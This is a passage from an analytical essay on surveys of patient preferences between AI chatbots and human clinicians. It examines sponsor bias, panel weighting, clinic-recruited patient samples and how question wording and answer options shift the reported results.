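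Salesforce wrote that 75% of Irish respondents would trust the provider's agent over a public chatbot, but its country table gives 62%, with 21% for the public chatbot and 18% undecided. Leaving out the undecided raises the share to 62/(62 + 21), or 75%.

Salesforce interviewed 400 people in each country and gave each country equal weight, so Ireland and New Zealand, with about five million people each, count for as much as the United States and Brazil. This has a limited effect on the overall result because answers were similar across countries, with the share choosing the portal ranging from 56% in Australia to 69% in Brazil.

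Other questions in the poll did compare AI with people. When told they could always ask for a human, 49% of respondents preferred to avoid waiting by using an AI agent for logistical tasks such as prescription refills or rescheduling, and 46% did not. Strong opponents outnumbered strong supporters, 22% to 14%. Salesforce put the result under the heading "For routine tasks, humans aren't worth the wait". In another question, 67% said they would rather have AI help at any hour than wait to speak to someone during office hours. That question compares AI now with a human later, so a respondent who simply dislikes waiting would choose the AI.

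Some of the findings Salesforce published do not help sell AI agents. Ninety percent of respondents expected human oversight of AI medical support, and in Salesforce's *Patients Trust Their Doctor's AI Agents 3x More Than Public AI* (2026), 91% said patients should have the right to opt out of AI-driven clinical recommendations. Both results agree with Pew's finding that American adults prefer human review. The release's evidence of growth is weaker. It compares the 2% of US adults who turned to AI for health information in 2024 with nearly 60% of consumers worldwide now. These are different populations, and the random-sample polls of 2025 and 2026 found that a quarter to a third of Americans used AI for this.

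BCG's survey comes closest to a proper preference question, because for each task people could choose a human alone, AI alone or a combination. EMARKETER's *Consumers value AI for health info, but prefer human guidance* gives the results by task.

| Task | Human and AI together | Human only |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and other administration | 46% | 32% |
| Summary of a doctor's visit | 45% | 37% |
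| General wellness guidance | 44% | 39% |
| Explanation of test results | 41% | 46% |
| Medication safety | 40% | 47% |
| Managing mental health | 34% | 53% |

The combination leads on the first three tasks and the human alone on the last three, where a mistake could do the most harm. For mental health, a majority wanted no AI. Administration is the only task for which EMARKETER gives the share who wanted AI alone, which was 12%.

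The table doesn't easily fit the headline. Business Today (2026) quotes BCG as saying that most people would rather deal with an AI-assisted human than an unassisted one, for example when having a test result explained. Yet on test results, 46% wanted a human only and 41% wanted the combination. BCG's own web article says instead that most respondents would prefer either AI alone or a human augmented by AI to a human alone. That could be narrowly true of test results, where 54% didn't want a human only, but not of mental health, where 53% did. The article also advises health leaders to "avoid being too cautious about AI", and BCG sells help with that work.

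BCG's widely repeated figure of nearly 60% for AI use counts AI-enabled wearables, sleep trackers and nutrition coaches as well as chatbots. The figure for chatbots was 33%. Like the 35-country survey, BCG's covered only internet users, so its results are a weaker guide to India or Peru than to Germany. EMARKETER's *Consumer Preference for Human-Only Care Over AI Increases for Higher-Stakes Medical Tasks* (2026) lists all three among the fifteen countries surveyed.

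Companies that sell human care tend to publish results that favour humans. Zocdoc, a service for booking doctors' appointments, commissioned a poll of 1,186 US adults in February 2026 and announced that the "vast majority" of patients still prefer a doctor to AI. Thriveworks, a therapy provider, reported in 2026 that 64% of Americans have less confidence in AI than in human therapists for mental health support and that 51% want AI to have no role in therapy. These results are plausible, and BCG, which has the opposite interest, found much the same on mental health. Because that finding goes against BCG's interest, its 53% is better evidence of a preference for human therapists than the same number would be from a therapy company.

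### What weighting can and cannot repair

A volunteer panel can be unrepresentative regardless of who sponsors the poll. Tebra published the ages of its respondents, who were 7% Gen Z, 54% millennials, 27% Gen X and 12% baby boomers or older. The corresponding shares of American adults in 2023 were roughly 14%, 28%, 25% and 33%. To correct for this, a pollster would count each millennial as about half a person (0.28/0.54) and each respondent in the oldest group as 2.75 people (0.33/0.12).

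Suppose that a third of the two younger groups and 15% of the two older ones had chosen the chatbot. The unweighted result would be

0.61 × 0.33 + 0.39 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26,

and the weighted one

0.42 × 0.33 + 0.58 × 0.15 ≈ 0.23.

So even a badly skewed age mix would have moved the headline by only about three points, and weighting would have repaired that. The repair has a cost in precision. The design effect is the sum, over the four groups, of the squared population share divided by the sample share:

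0.14²/0.07 + 0.28²/0.54 + 0.25²/0.27 + 0.33²/0.12 ≈ 1.56.

The 1,000 interviews would then give about as much information as 640. Tebra may have made such a correction, since it invited readers to ask for its weighting variables.

Weighting cannot replace answers from people a poll never interviewed. The four generations in Tebra's poll add up to 100% of respondents, so unless it counted the oldest people as boomers, it interviewed nobody over about 77. Giving 65-year-olds extra weight makes up for this only if 80-year-olds would have answered the same way. Every online poll that leaves out people without internet access has the same problem.

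Pollsters can only partly correct for an excess of heavy internet users. They can weight for time spent online, as Pew does, but not for the curiosity about new technology that probably leads some people to join paid panels.

Weighting doesn't correct careless or false answers, and can increase their effect on the results. Someone who clicks through a survey at random may claim any age. If such a person had claimed to be a boomer in Tebra's survey, an age-weighted result would have counted their false answers 2.75 times. Courtney Kennedy's warning that opt-in polls go wrong on young adults also matters because the results for under-30s are usually the most quoted part of a poll about AI therapy.

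Respondents who agree with everything inflate both pro-AI and anti-AI results. If they made up 7% of a sample, as in Pew's opt-in survey before screening, a reported 25% choosing a chatbot over therapy would mean a true share of (0.25 − 0.07)/0.93, or about 19%. BetterHelp's 74% would fall only to 72%. These respondents distort small shares most, which is one reason to doubt the highest estimates of how many people have used AI as a therapist.

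Answers written by AI are harder to catch. A person who is paid per survey can paste the questions into a chatbot, and a program can do so for many accounts at once. Trap questions catch people who aren't reading, but a chatbot processes every question and can give a consistent age, sex and state. Weighting then treats the fake respondent as a real one. This is a particular problem in polls about AI, because nobody knows whether a chatbot's survey answers would lean for or against chatbots. A pollster can reduce the problem by checking identities, limiting how many surveys an account may take and removing suspicious open-ended answers, but has to do this before weighting.

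### AI nurses

The best-known figures on AI nurses come from Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents phone patients about non-diagnostic matters. The company has studied what helps patients connect emotionally with its agents, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution published some of the results. Asked "Did you feel this AI cared about you?", 88.2% answered yes, and 88.9% said they felt comfortable confiding in the AI.

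The respondents were at least 1,002 licensed nurses acting as patients. In the first phase of such tests, by Hippocratic AI's account, American doctors and nurses checked that the agent completed every critical item for a given task, concentrating on the speed and flow of conversation, task completion and factual accuracy. In the second, actors, nurses and doctors read a fictional patient's background and medical history, then phoned the agent as that patient. As a control, the company set up similar calls between a fictional patient and a human nurse.

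Having nurses play patients is a reasonable way to test a product before it speaks to anyone who is ill, but it is a poor measure of what patients feel. A nurse playing a patient isn't frightened or in pain, knows how a check-in call is supposed to go, and has nothing to lose if the agent misunderstands. When such a nurse says the AI "cared about you", the nurse is describing how it treated a character. The bias may not all favour the AI, since nurses may judge a clumsy question more harshly than patients would, and some may resent a product designed to do part of their job. But nurses who strongly dislike the idea of an AI nurse probably didn't volunteer to test one.

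It is also hard to tell whether 88% is high, because people tend to answer yes to a polite question about a polite caller. If 95% of the role players felt that the human nurse cared about them, the AI did worse, and if 70% did, it did better. The control calls make it possible to compare the two scores, which would be more informative than the AI's score alone.

In a March 2025 release, Hippocratic AI said it had since developed Polaris 3.0 with extensive feedback from patients and their providers. It put the system's clinical accuracy at 99.38%, up from 96.79% for the first version, but accuracy doesn't measure whether patients would choose the agent. In *Built For Trust*, the company now reports more than 200 million patient interactions, which shows how widely health systems have bought the product. A patient who answers a call that a hospital arranged hasn't chosen an AI over a nurse,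 and the page's praise for the agent comes from health system executives, who are the company's customers. The share of patients who hang up or ask for a human after the agent says it is an AI would be better evidence of what patients want.

Hippocratic AI has also funded small grants that the American Nurses Foundation awarded to three nurse-led teams for projects that use AI, on matters such as patient safety and preventable deaths. Readers should know about the funding when the results appear, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

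Some polls have asked the general public about the work of AI nurses. In Salesforce's eight-country poll, 70% of respondents said they would feel less confused if an AI agent checked in with them after an appointment. This suggests that many people would accept such a call, but they might welcome a nurse's call more. The alternative in the question was presumably no call at all, which is what most patients get. In Verasight's May 2026 poll, which named both a human and an AI agent, most people trusted only a human with emotional support and with concerns about their medication, both of which often come up in a nurse's check-in call. Salesforce itself advises caution about automated calls in cancer care and mental health, warning that they can alienate vulnerable patients, or endanger them if a critical message is lost.

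## Surveys of people who are in treatment

In national polls, most adults have to imagine being ill. Researchers who survey patients put similar questions to people who have a diagnosis and can compare a chatbot with a clinician they already see. A person who takes antipsychotic medication, for example, knows what it is like to ask a psychiatrist about side effects, and suffers the consequences if the answer is wrong. But these patients usually have their own clinician in mind, and researchers mostly recruit them through the clinic that treats them. Both facts affect the answers, so it is better to read these surveys separately from the national polls than to average the results.

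### Psychiatric patients in Zagreb and Sarajevo

*Patients prefer human psychiatrists over chatbots* (Arbanas, Periša and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 89 outpatients of a psychiatric hospital in Croatia and a clinic in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Nearly a third had schizophrenia or a related disorder, and most of the others had anxiety, stress-related or mood disorders. The patients asked ChatGPT and Pomozi, a Croatian-language chatbot for psychological support, the same questions they had asked their psychiatrist or pharmacist. They then rated their satisfaction with each source from 1 (not at all satisfied) to 5 (very satisfied).

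| Source | Answers about their disorder | Answers about their medication |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | 4.67 | 4.51 |
| Pharmacist | – | 3.94 |
| ChatGPT | 3.66 | 3.45 |
| Pomozi | 3.66 | 3.44 |

The paper gives no version number for ChatGPT. At the time the free version ran on GPT-3.5.

A score of 4 meant "satisfied", so patients were mildly pleased with the chatbots and very pleased with their psychiatrists. Patients rated pharmacists, who are experts on medication, 0.57 points below psychiatrists on that subject, and rated ChatGPT another 0.49 points lower. More than half of the gap between psychiatrists and ChatGPT was therefore also present between two groups of human experts. Part of the gap probably reflects patients' existing relationship with their psychiatrist, who had their history, whereas they used each chatbot only once. Patients also knew which answers came from a machine,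 and might have rated unlabelled answers differently.

About 49% of patients found it easier to ask their psychiatrist a question than to ask ChatGPT, and 12.5% found ChatGPT easier. The other 39% presumably saw no difference. No patient thought either chatbot was more professional and knowledgeable than their psychiatrist. Only about one in eight had asked ChatGPT about their disorder before the study, so most were judging it on their first attempt.

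*AI in Psychiatry*, a conference abstract by Arbanas, Badurina and colleagues (2026), gives its sample as 121 outpatients from one Croatian and one Bosnian institution. It is almost certainly a second report of the 2023 survey, not a larger follow-up, so treating the two publications as independent would count the same patients twice. The scores match to the second decimal (4.67 for psychiatrists, 3.94 for pharmacists, 3.66 for ChatGPT), 61% of the patients are women in both, and 121 is the number of patients the team invited in 2023, 32 of whom declined. The abstract adds that patients named constant availability and instant answers as the main advantage of chatbots, and the lack of personal contact as the main drawback.

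### Anxious patients who wanted a human involved

Interviews can show the conditions people attach to their answers. Lee, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, interviewed 29 patients of UMass Memorial Health, a US hospital system, who reported mild to moderate anxiety. The interviews began in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and most of the patients knew chatbots from shops and banks. One complained that with those chatbots, "all you ever want is to talk to a real person".

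Twenty-one of the 29 people were hesitantly positive about AI in mental health care, often because therapists are hard to find. Seventeen doubted its empathy, its competence or the privacy of what they told it. At least nine people must have expressed both views, an overlap that a single yes-or-no question would not have shown.

The interviewers ran short of time and asked only 17 patients how much human involvement they would need. Eleven rejected AI with no human involved. A few accepted it, and one of them said that writing to a machine removes the worry of being judged. But almost all expected a human to step in if a user mentioned suicide, self-harm or harming someone else. That expectation matters more than the 65% who rejected AI alone, because that figure would have a margin of error of about 23 points even for a random sample. Most of these patients wanted a chatbot as an addition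 to therapy and worried that other people would treat it as a replacement.

### Cancer patients who chose both

*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (Hilbers, Nekain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies covering 2,114 patients in 15 countries. Nine of the studies, with about 1,300 patients, compared care from AI alone, from a physician alone and from a physician who uses AI. In all nine, patients tended to prefer a physician who uses AI. In Goessinger and colleagues' study of melanoma patients, 166 of 199 (83%) preferred AI-assisted screening to screening by a physician alone or an AI alone.

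That is far above the 34% to 46% who chose the combination in BCG's poll of internet users, but the cancer patients were mostly considering a tool that supports a doctor's decision, while BCG also asked about managing mental health and explaining test results. The review is therefore more relevant to AI used by clinicians than to chatbots. In several of the studies, patients' trust in the AI depended on their physician endorsing it. A study by Klotz and colleagues did test a chatbot, and its 17 pancreatic cancer patients rated the chatbot's answers slightly above specialists' answers for empathy, clarity and content.

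The review also found some patients who would trust AI alone, particularly if it had proved more accurate than doctors. It included very few of the sickest patients, as only 99 of the 2,114 had metastatic cancer. Hilbers and colleagues suggest that these patients may have a distinct fear that a poor prognosis from an AI would steer them towards less aggressive treatment.

### A doctor with worse information

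*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) compared a doctor's answers with GPT-4o's among 36 patients awaiting a hip replacement at the Charité hospital in Berlin in mid-2024. Surgeons must explain an operation and its risks before a patient consents to it, and patients use that meeting to ask questions. A doctor answered the first 12 patients. For the next 12, the doctor typed each question into ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and read the reply aloud word for word. The last 12 got replies from GPT-4o working from the hospital's own document of common questions and answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

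Several times during the meeting, patients chose between an AI with significantly better information but no contact with a physician, and a human physician with poorer information. On average, all three groups preferred the physician every time. The paper's abstract calls the preference for physician-led consent strong, but the average ratings ranged from 0.58 to 2.33, where 1 meant a slight preference for the physician and 2 a moderate one. Patients agreed much more firmly that a human doctor's involvement is essential, averaging 5.50 to 6.65 on a seven-point scale. That statement is easier to endorse because it doesn't mention accepting poorer information in exchange.

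The preference for a physician was weakest among patients whose chatbot used the hospital's document. This difference existed before anyone had used a chatbot (0.83, against 1.83 in the group with plain GPT-4o), so the better chatbot can't explain it. The researchers had assigned patients to groups in order of enrolment, not at random, and with 12 people in each group, chance could easily produce such a gap. No group's preference changed significantly during the meeting, so using a chatbot seems to have had little effect on preference.

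The patients' behavior looks more favorable to AI. Those answered by a doctor alone asked 20 questions in total, those using plain GPT-4o asked 39, and those using the document-based version asked 52. Perhaps people feel less shy about taking up a machine's time. But a physician sat in the room throughout and corrected the chatbot's errors at the end. Of plain GPT-4o's 39 answers, 15 contained false or misleading material, as did 5 of the 52 based on the document. None of the 36 patients experienced the option they were rejecting, an AI with no doctor present.

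### Patient surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys in mental health clinics have measured use more often than preference. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, questioned consecutive new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, from October 2025 to March 2026. Of the 812 who answered, 30% had consulted an AI chatbot about their mental health. Nearly all who named a product named a general-purpose chatbot, usually ChatGPT, which was the example in the question. Use was about as common among patients already in therapy (32%) as among those who had never had therapy (27%).

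On scales from 0 to 100, users rated their overall experience 59 on average and their trust in the answers 50. Experiences during crises were worse. Of the 197 users who answered a question about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of them said it had not helped. Crisis users could only answer "helpful" or "not helpful", so both groups probably include some people whose experience was lukewarm.

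These figures also give reason to doubt some results from online panels. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* found that 35% of 1,805 American panel members aged 18 to 49 used AI at least weekly for mental health support. In Essen, 148 patients reported using it at least weekly. Even if all of them were under 50, and every user who skipped the question about frequency was also under 50 and used it weekly, the share among the clinic's under-50s would be 32%. It would be odd for people seeking psychotherapy to use chatbots less than the general public does. Americans may use AI more than Germans, but the panel's figure is probably too high. Rousmaniere and colleagues found that 48.7% used AI for support, but only among people who already used AI and reported mental health problems.

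*From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification* (Lo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 511 young psychiatric outpatients in Hong Kong in July and August 2025. Their average age was 15. Two thirds had used general-purpose chatbots. According to the paper's summary, they did so for emotional concerns, but the results section describes only familiarity with chatbots, so the figure is an unreliable measure of how many sought support. More than half of the users had held fewer than ten conversations.

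Patients with physical illnesses tend to distinguish AI that assists a doctor from AI that replaces one. Among 300 patients in *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026), 55% were receptive to AI reading scans, but only 35% were comfortable with AI chatbots, and 70% feared that AI would damage the relationship between surgeon and patient. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* (2026), 78% thought AI would be useful in health care, but 50% would not trust a computer to make medical decisions and 23% would. Heart patients in Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, surveyed for *Patients' Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* (2026), showed little support for letting algorithms make decisions. The widest survey, *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among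 Hospital Patients* by Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), covered 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of these patients, 58% viewed AI in health care favourably, but patients still preferred physicians to lead decisions.

Evidence from primary care is thinner. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (2026) surveyed 2,202 patients at Stanford, 1,280 of them after a primary care visit. Their clinicians had used software that records a visit and drafts the notes, and 74% of the patients wanted it used again. The patients still saw their doctor, so the result can't show whether they would consult a chatbot instead. Hutnyan wrote in *Patient use of AI chatbots* (September 2026) that almost nothing is known in medicine about how patients use general-purpose chatbots. The Essen survey, published a month later, adds a little evidence on psychotherapy, but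 Hutnyan's claim is still nearly true of family medicine.

### Who is missing from a clinic's waiting room

Recruiting through clinics biases these results, first of all in favor of the clinicians. People who dislike their psychiatrist tend to stop coming, so current patients are more satisfied on average than all the people who have ever seen one. Some of the researchers in Zagreb and Sarajevo also worked at the institutions whose psychiatrists the patients were rating. A patient who expects to see the same doctor next month may hesitate to give a low score.

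The same recruitment can make chatbots look worse. Someone whose panic attacks eased after a few weeks of talking to ChatGPT has less reason to book an appointment, so the Essen clinic is less likely to survey them. Of the people there who had used a chatbot in a crisis, 68% found it unhelpful, and all of them had gone on to seek psychotherapy. But the surveys also miss some of the people whom chatbots serve worst. Lee and colleagues excluded anyone with a past suicide attempt or psychosis, and Arbanas and colleagues left out inpatients, partly for fear that the topic of AI might feed delusions.

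Refusals add to the uncertainty. Of 784 potentially eligible patients at UMass Memorial, 29 completed the study, which is under 4%. The Hong Kong team kept no record of who declined. The Essen clinic did better because it asked patients as a routine part of their first visit, and 812 of 1,048 answered. Diel and colleagues used age, sex and diagnosis to predict use among those who skipped the question. The prediction was 29.5%, almost the same as the 30.1% among those who answered. This is reassuring, but the two groups could still differ in something the study didn't measure, such as embarrassment.

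People who never reached care are the largest group missing from these surveys. Lee and colleagues cite a pre-pandemic estimate that only 41% of American adults with an anxiety, mood or substance use disorder had received treatment in the previous year. If the 65% who rejected AI without a human represented everyone in treatment exactly, they would make up 0.41 × 0.65 ≈ 27% of all adults with these disorders. Without surveying untreated people, we could then say only that the share of all these adults who would reject it lies between 27%, if no untreated person did, and 27% + 59% = 86%, if they all did.

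Chatbots have also changed since these surveys. The patients in Zagreb and Sarajevo probably used GPT-3.5, those in Berlin heard GPT-4o, and the UMass patients tried a prototype that followed a scripted tree of replies. The chatbot might well score higher if the Croatian and Bosnian study were repeated with a current model. The Berlin result depends less on the model, because patients there were told to assume that the AI had the better information and still chose the doctor.

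### Whether patients' choices should count most

Defenders of this research can reply that small samples of patients are more useful than large samples of healthy people, because patients are the ones who will get the care. Serious illness seems to change behaviour. Of 20 newly diagnosed cancer patients interviewed for *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* (2026), all of whom used chatbots, 12 said they used them more after the diagnosis. Healthy people can only guess how they would act in that situation, so their answers are a poor substitute for those of patients.

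*Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?* (Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn, 2026) surveyed 451 people who were in therapy or waiting for it, 520 adults matched to the US census and 658 clinicians, all recruited through Prolific, an online panel. Everyone rated the same descriptions of an AI chatbot and an AI avatar as therapists. The general sample was the most optimistic about both, and clinicians were more sceptical. The descriptions were generous to AI, since respondents read that most people find "it's as if they are texting with a human therapist". That wording may have raised every group's scores, but it can't easily explain the differences between groups. Recruitment through clinics can't explain why these patients were more cautious than the general public. But the study included no clinic-recruited patients for comparison, so it can't show how much that kind of recruitment changes the answers.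 Polls of the general public may still overstate how much patients want an AI therapist.

But in the same study, people's acceptance of AI therapy was more closely tied to their general attitude to AI than to whether they were patients, clinicians or neither, though being in treatment made some difference.

How much weight patients' answers deserve also depends on the decision. If a hospital is considering using a chatbot instead of a doctor in consent meetings, people awaiting surgery are the right ones to ask, and the Berlin patients preferred the doctor. If a health service is considering offering a chatbot to people who can't get a therapist, satisfied patients of a psychiatrist are a poor guide because they already have care. People waiting for treatment would be better to ask. Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn surveyed 53 such people but grouped them with 398 people already in therapy.

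## How question wording changes the result

In the autumn of 2026, two American pollsters published results, two weeks apart, that seem to contradict each other. The first, from Pew Research Center, found that 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable if their own doctor used AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, and 30% would be comfortable, as Pasquini reported. The second, from Gallup, found that more than half of adults were comfortable with AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*).

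The Gallup respondents accepted AI on the condition that a clinician could "review and override" its decisions. Pew set no such condition. Its chart describes the situation as "if their doctor used AI for things like diagnoses and treatments", which doesn't specify what the doctor does with the AI's answer. Some respondents may have pictured a specialist who treats it as a second opinion, and others a doctor who simply repeats it.

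Gallup asked about a larger role for AI than Pew did, with AI making the decision rather than only helping a doctor. If people cared only about how much the AI does, Gallup should have found less comfort than Pew. It found at least 20 points more, so the clinician's power to overrule the AI in Gallup's question probably accounts for most of the difference. Pew's survey supports this reading, because about half or more of the same respondents accepted AI for analysing scans and explaining lab results if a human did the final review.

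News reports add their own wording. In *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, Thompson (2026) wrote of the same Gallup poll that most Americans are comfortable with AI "weighing in on" their health care, which would give AI much less power than making the decisions.

Two other surveys of US adults got results above and below Pew's. Ohio State's January 2026 poll of 1,007 people, run by SSRS, found that 42% were open to AI as part of their care. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that only about a quarter were comfortable with health care providers using AI.

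| Survey | What respondents considered | Favourable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Handler and colleagues | Health care providers using AI | About 25% comfortable |
| Pew | Their doctor using AI for things like diagnoses and treatments | 30% comfortable |
| Ohio State | AI as part of their care | 42% open to it |
| Gallup | AI making diagnosis and treatment decisions that a clinician can review and override | More than 50% comfortable |

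Results in these surveys could range from 25% to more than 50% without anyone changing their mind. "Open to" is a weaker commitment than "comfortable", since people can be open to something that makes them uneasy, such as an operation. The answer options also differed, which explains much of the low figure at the top of the table.

### "Not sure" and "neutral"

Pew had already asked respondents in December 2022 how comfortable they would be with a provider who "relied on AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments" (Pew Research Center, *Survey question wording and topline*, 2023). Of those surveyed, 7% said they would be very comfortable, 32% somewhat comfortable, 37% somewhat uncomfortable and 23% very uncomfortable. The question had no "not sure" option, and 1% skipped it.

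The totals for 2022 were therefore 60% uncomfortable and 39% comfortable. In 2026 they were 60% and 30%, with 10% not sure. It would be easy to report that comfort had fallen by nine points in under four years, but Pew had also added an answer. If everyone who chose "not sure" in 2026 would otherwise have said "somewhat comfortable", comfort would have been 40%, the same as before within the margin of error. If they would have split like everyone else, it would have been

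30/(30 + 60) ≈ 33%,

a fall of six points. The comparable figure for 2026 lies somewhere between 30% and 40%, so the two surveys can't show whether comfort fell at all. Pew's question about health outcomes for patients, which kept the same three answers, hardly moved. In 2022, 38% expected better outcomes, and in 2026, 37% did. This makes a large fall in comfort less likely, although a person can expect good results from AI and still dislike the idea of it.

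The verb in Pew's question may also have changed since 2022. The 2026 chart has "used", but *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* has "relied on", the 2022 wording. A doctor who relies on AI sounds more dependent on it than one who uses it, so a switch to "used" would probably have raised reported comfort and hidden part of any fall.

The 2022 survey also shows how many people choose "not sure" when they can. Pew told 5,511 respondents about chatbots designed to support mental health, and 68% had heard nothing at all about them. When asked how much of an advance the chatbots were, 47% chose "not sure". Pew then asked the same people whether they would want to use one, without offering that option, and only 1% left the question blank. The largest group, 41%, said "probably not". Many of these people presumably had no view and picked the mildest negative answer,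 so the well-known finding that 79% would not want a mental health chatbot mixes firm refusals with guesses.

Other questions in the June 2026 survey, printed in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), list "not sure" last on the screen, after a blank line. Phone interviewers read it aloud as "Or are you not sure?" Offering the option invites undecided people to say so, but it probably also attracts some who would have chosen another answer after a little more thought.

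A neutral midpoint has a similar effect. In Handler and colleagues' survey, nearly a third of respondents were neutral about their provider using AI, about a quarter were comfortable, and a little over 40% were uncomfortable. The majority against AI in Pew's poll is therefore a minority in this one. The study's headline is that only one American in four is comfortable, but it could as accurately have said that fewer than half are uncomfortable. Even more respondents chose the midpoint on other questions, including 44% on physicians using AI to generate second opinions and 40.3% on whether they trusted AI more or less than clinicians for health information. If the trust question had required respondents to pick a side, either side could have ended up with a majority.

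### One set of opinions, several results

The options a poll leaves out can affect its result as much as the options it includes. In a hypothetical survey, 100 people rank three kinds of care: a clinician who uses AI, a clinician alone, and AI alone.

| People | First choice | If only AI alone and a clinician alone are on offer |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Clinician using AI | Clinician |
| 10 | Clinician using AI | AI |
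| 35 | Clinician alone | Clinician |
| 15 | AI alone | AI |

The same group of patients can produce different results depending on the question. Of 100 patients, for example, 15 might prefer AI alone, 50 a combination of AI and a human clinician, and 35 a human alone. A survey that offers all three options finds that 15% choose AI. If the survey leaves out the combination, the 50 people who preferred it have to choose between AI and a human. If 10 of them choose AI, the result is 25%. If the survey instead asks whether people are open to AI with human oversight, the result is 65% if everyone who preferred either AI option says yes and the other 35 say no.

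All of these results are correct. The forced choice also inflates support for the clinician alone, to 75%, although only 35 people wanted that most. Tebra's "one in four" could have arisen the same way, from a public in which far fewer people would choose a chatbot if they could also choose a therapist who uses AI.

Suppose that, of 100 people, 50 prefer AI supervised by a clinician, 15 prefer AI alone and 35 prefer a clinician alone. If a poll asks whether they are open to supervised AI, 65% will say yes, assuming that everyone who prefers AI alone would accept supervision and no one who prefers a clinician alone would accept AI. Answers in a real poll might differ. Some of the 15 may like AI because no human reads what they type, and if five of them refused oversight, the figure would be 60%. Some of the 35 might accept supervised AI as their second choice, and if 20 of them did, the figure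 would rise from 65% to 85%. Questions about openness tend to give the highest numbers because they count a second or third choice as a yes. In the studies that Hilbers and colleagues reviewed, cancer patients mostly chose the combination of AI and a clinician, but they could do so only because the researchers had offered it.

### Comfort with a chatbot "instead of a human therapist"

In May 2024 YouGov polled 1,500 US adults, and 34% said they would be comfortable sharing mental health concerns with an AI chatbot instead of a human therapist. Among adults under 30 the share was 55%, while 73% of people over 65 said they would be uncomfortable.

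The phrase "instead of a human therapist" makes this look like a preference question, but respondents rated only their comfort with the chatbot, so some of the 34% may still have preferred the therapist. Someone can also prefer the chatbot while being uncomfortable with it, such as a man who finds it agonising to talk about his feelings to anyone but would find a chatbot slightly less bad. Comfort ratings can therefore overstate or understate preference for the chatbot, and without a matching question about the therapist, we can't tell which error is larger.

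YouGov also described the chatbot as "confidential", which could have eased privacy concerns. Among respondents who were familiar with mental health chatbots, 46% worried about privacy and data. The survey doesn't show how many of the 34% would still have been comfortable if YouGov had said that the company might store the conversation. When YouGov asked in April 2026 about working with an AI therapist instead of having an in-person visit, 23% were comfortable. The 11-point fall may reflect a real change in opinion, but the wording also changed. "Working with an AI therapist" sounds like a course of treatment, while sharing a concern could mean sending a single message.

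Questions that compare humans and AI directly can also produce different results. In Handler and colleagues' survey, 88.4% said a health care provider would be better than a chatbot at helping them understand their care plan, but two fifths of the same respondents chose the midpoint when comparing their trust in AI and clinicians for health information. Some of this difference is probably due to the subject of the question, since a provider has usually written the care plan and knows the patient, whereas "health information" could mean the side effects of ibuprofen.

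### The task and how the pollster describes it

Pew's 2022 survey briefly described four uses of AI to respondents, then asked whether they would personally want each one. Most respondents had heard nothing at all about three of the four, while 59% had heard at least a little about the fourth, surgical robots.

| Use of AI | Part of Pew's description | Definitely or probably want it |
|---|---|---|
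| Screening for skin cancer | Learns patterns from large numbers of images of skin | 65% |
| Robots that perform parts of surgery | Make precise and steady movements | 39% |
| Deciding the amount of pain medication after surgery | Programs designed to limit the abuse of pain medications | 31% |
| Chatbot for mental health support | Responds "without the involvement of a human" | 20% |

Each respondent saw two of the four questions. The same 5,511 people were asked about skin cancer and the chatbot, so the 45-point gap between those answers does not come from differences between samples. A headline could honestly give any number in the last column as "the share of Americans who want AI in their care."

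Some of the gap must come from the descriptions. Pew told respondents that no human is involved in the chatbot, which is true of such products but is also what many people object to. Pew didn't say whether a dermatologist would look at the skin cancer result, and most respondents probably assumed that one would. In the question on pain medication, a patient who has just had surgery might take "limit the abuse" to mean less pain relief. Both the task and its description changed from question to question, so the survey can't separate their effects.

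Pew also didn't tell respondents how accurate the AI would be, and more of them wanted it for the use where more expected it to help. Fifty-five percent thought AI would make skin cancer diagnoses more accurate, and 65% wanted it used in their own screening. For pain treatment, 26% thought AI would improve it, and 31% wanted it used in their care.

Some researchers tell respondents how accurate to assume the AI is. A Berlin team, for example, told patients awaiting hip surgery to assume that the AI had significantly better information than the physician. Such an instruction makes the answers easier to interpret, because a patient who still chooses the doctor must value something other than information. But the result then applies only to an AI that really is better informed, and some respondents may not believe the premise.

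Even a list of tasks can be worded to favour one answer. Verasight found that 62.9% of respondents would "only trust a human provider" to adjust medicines. Respondents selected the tasks for which they would trust only a human, so anyone who skipped an item in a hurry was counted as not insisting on a human for that task. Pew instead had respondents choose between AI alone, AI with review, and no AI for each task, which takes longer but records a decision on every one.

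### Scales, statements and order

Most comfort and trust questions use a scale, so the reported percentage depends on which answers are added together. From the 2022 Pew question, a newspaper could report that 7% of Americans were comfortable with a provider who relied on AI, counting only those who said "very", or that 39% were, counting those who said "somewhat" as well.

A lopsided scale makes it harder to decide which answers to count as comfortable. Pew Research Center asked people who use chatbots for health about their comfort with sharing personal health information with one. Three of the five answers expressed some comfort, and "somewhat" was in the middle. The share counted as comfortable is 29% if only the top two answers are included, and 71% if the 42% who gave the middle answer are added.

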